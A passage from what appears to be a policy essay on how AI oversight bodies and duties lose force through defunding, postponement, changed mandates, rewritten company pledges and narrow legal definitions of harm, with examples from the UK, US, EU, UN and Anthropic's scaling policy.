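Mandatory audits give the firms that sell them a commercial reason to return to the subject. These firms, which sit outside government, will train staff, write guides and lobby against repeal, much like the clients of the agencies Peters and Hogwood describe. But the developer hires the auditor, who may be lenient to win the contract again next year. A compliance audit also shows mainly whether a company did what the law and its own framework required, so a company whose framework promises little can pass easily.

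### Institutes and a panel without deadlines for anyone else

Britain and the United States each set up an institute in 2023 to test AI models. At first, no law said what either institute had to test or when, and both relied on companies to give them access voluntarily. An institute in that position can stop publishing, or a company can stop cooperating, without breaking the law.

The institutes do have specialists who understand the models and would be hard to replace. They also have counterparts abroad. According to Kraus, Japan, Canada and South Korea announced plans for their own institutes, and in autumn 2024 the United States announced a network that also included Australia, France and the EU. These contacts make it a little harder to close an institute quietly, because foreign colleagues will ask what happened to the joint work.

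In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a standing scientific panel and a yearly meeting on AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. Every year they must summarise the evidence on the opportunities, risks and effects of non-military AI. They present the summary at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting of governments and others that began in Geneva in July 2026 and moves to New York in 2027.

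The panel's brief is wide enough to cover slow problems such as institutions losing skills, but its reports may not prescribe policies, and governments that attend the dialogue need not respond to its findings. Few governments have anyone who does for AI what Britain's official climate advisers did before the 2019 law. A country could fix this without waiting for the UN, for example by requiring a minister to tell parliament, within six months of each yearly summary, how she will respond to it.

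### Closing a body without repealing its law

The US Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to advise its members on the effects of new technologies. An equal number of Democrats and Republicans sat on its board. The office produced about 750 studies, including one in 1985 on how computers would affect office work. After Republicans won both chambers in the 1994 elections and promised to cut spending, Congress stopped funding the office, which cost roughly $22 million a year, and it closed in September 1995.

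Congress never repealed the law that created the office, so the duty to advise still exists in law, but nobody carries it out. Supporters have tried several times to restore the funding. In 2019, 24 years after the office was defunded, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, set up a larger science and technology team that does some of the same work. A slow problem could have become permanent during those 24 years.

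The office's funding needed a vote every year, so its opponents had to win only one vote to defund it. The EU's yearly review is safer because it continues by default. It lasts as long as the Commission's power to amend the high-risk list, which runs for five years from August 2024 and then renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects. California's law contains both kinds of duty. Its yearly reports have no end date, but a group meant to plan a public computing centre starts work only if the legislature funds it, and dissolves when it delivers its report.

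### Keeping the body and changing its task

Changing an institute's task may get little news coverage, even though closing it would attract criticism. When the British institute changed its name in 2025, it also said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech, although the government had promised in 2023 that the institute would study bias and misinformation. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and its new tasks included guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments".

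Kraus acknowledges that the British change could be called mostly branding, and both institutes kept working on security risks from advanced models. In Peters and Hogwood's data, a change like this would probably count as continued activity. But for someone who cared about bias, the institute had dropped the subject, even though it stayed open. A founding law might have forced ministers to defend the change in parliament first. It would also have slowed useful changes, which matters when the models change every few months.

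### Putting a duty off

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring or public services, and a year later for AI in products such as medical devices. The Digital Omnibus moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Lawmakers said that the technical standards were late and that many countries had not yet set up authorities to enforce the rules. Their argument was reasonable, since companies would have had to spend money without knowing what counted as compliance.

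The delay matters a great deal for the ministry that uses AI to decide benefit claims, because its system would very likely be on the high-risk list, which covers systems that public authorities use to judge eligibility for essential benefits. The Act requires the people who oversee such a system to have the necessary competence and training, and to know that they may rely on it too much. This requirement comes closer to protecting caseworkers' skills than anything in the American laws.

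But the ministry has until 2 August 2030 to comply if it installs the system before December 2027 and does not significantly redesign it. If it started using the system in 2026 and its most experienced staff left within three years, they would be gone a year before anyone had to check that the remaining staff were competent. The same amending law weakened a more general duty. Organisations that use AI originally had to ensure that their staff understood it well enough, but now they only have to take measures that support such understanding.

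Postponing the rules also weakens the yearly review. The first report said repeatedly that officials could not judge the high-risk list without practical experience of the rules. They will now have none before 2028, so it may still be too early to judge the list at the next reviews.

### Rewriting a voluntary promise

A company can change its own rules faster than a government can change a law. In 2023 Anthropic adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied the training and release of more capable models to stronger safeguards and included a promise to pause if those safeguards were not ready. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise when Anthropic lacks a significant lead over its competitors.

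Anthropic argued that pausing alone might make the world less safe, because developers with weaker protections would continue and set the pace. This is a serious argument, and supporters of the old promise have to explain who would have followed Anthropic's example. But the new condition weakens the promise when competition is closest, which is probably when companies are under the most pressure to cut corners.

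Anthropic did keep a form of standing obligation, since its new policy requires it to publish a roadmap of its safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models. The company will therefore continue to tell readers about the danger, though it has made fewer promises about what it will do. The reports could still help a legislature that wanted to make every developer pause, which would answer Anthropic's objection to pausing alone.

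California's law would not prevent such a rewrite. A developer may weaken the framework it publishes under the law if it explains the change within 30 days, which at least gives critics a document to respond to. The developer can be penalized for breaking its framework but not for promising too little, so its lawyers have a reason to keep the promises modest.

### Problems that the law does not name

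Even a well-funded body with a firm deadline may spend little time on slow problems if its founding law describes a different kind of harm. Under California's law, a catastrophic risk must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from "a single incident". If an AI system wrongly refused benefits to 10,000 households over ten years, there would be no single incident to report. For the same reason, the law cannot cover a gradual loss of human influence, however large.

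The Department of Technology's yearly advice will not correct this unless officials go beyond their instructions. They must consider whether the law covers the right models and companies, but the legislature did not ask them to review the definition of catastrophic risk. In Illinois too, auditors will check frameworks that are about catastrophic risk. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois law as modelled largely on those of California and New York.

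The EU's review is more open to slow harms because officials ask outsiders what the lists have missed. One member state and several organisations raised the effects of chatbots that offer companionship or emotional support, and the European Commission promised to monitor them closely. This is a small success, since the high-risk list does not name the problem. But most of these chatbots fall outside the existing high-risk areas, and the Commission does not have to consider new areas before August 2028.

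The Commission's evidence also covers sudden harms better than slow ones. Its main database of incidents draws mostly on news stories, and officials set aside reports of risks that had not yet harmed anyone. The ministry's loss of skill would not make the news until there was a serious failure. Several organisations asked for clearer coverage of AI in welfare benefits, and officials agreed to watch that area, but they plan to collect data only on actual harm to people. That data could show hardly any wrongful refusals in a year when half the staff who could recognise one had left.

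The Army Corps of Engineers gives some hope that a long-standing body can learn to take on a new problem, though it had the help of a 1969 law that made federal agencies study the environmental effects of their projects. A body can start to monitor a problem that its duties don't name when outsiders press it to, as the Commission did with AI companions. But such a body will probably not keep monitoring the problem through years of low interest unless somebody adds it to those duties.

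For the ministry, this could take one clause in the law on benefits, requiring an independent inspector to run the planted-error test every year and publish the result by 31 March. The clause should also set a consequence if no result appears, because otherwise officials could let the test lapse in a quiet year. For example, the AI system could lose its authority to decide claims alone until the inspector had published a result. The ministry would then face a backlog within weeks, which would give the minister a strong reason to make sure the test took place.
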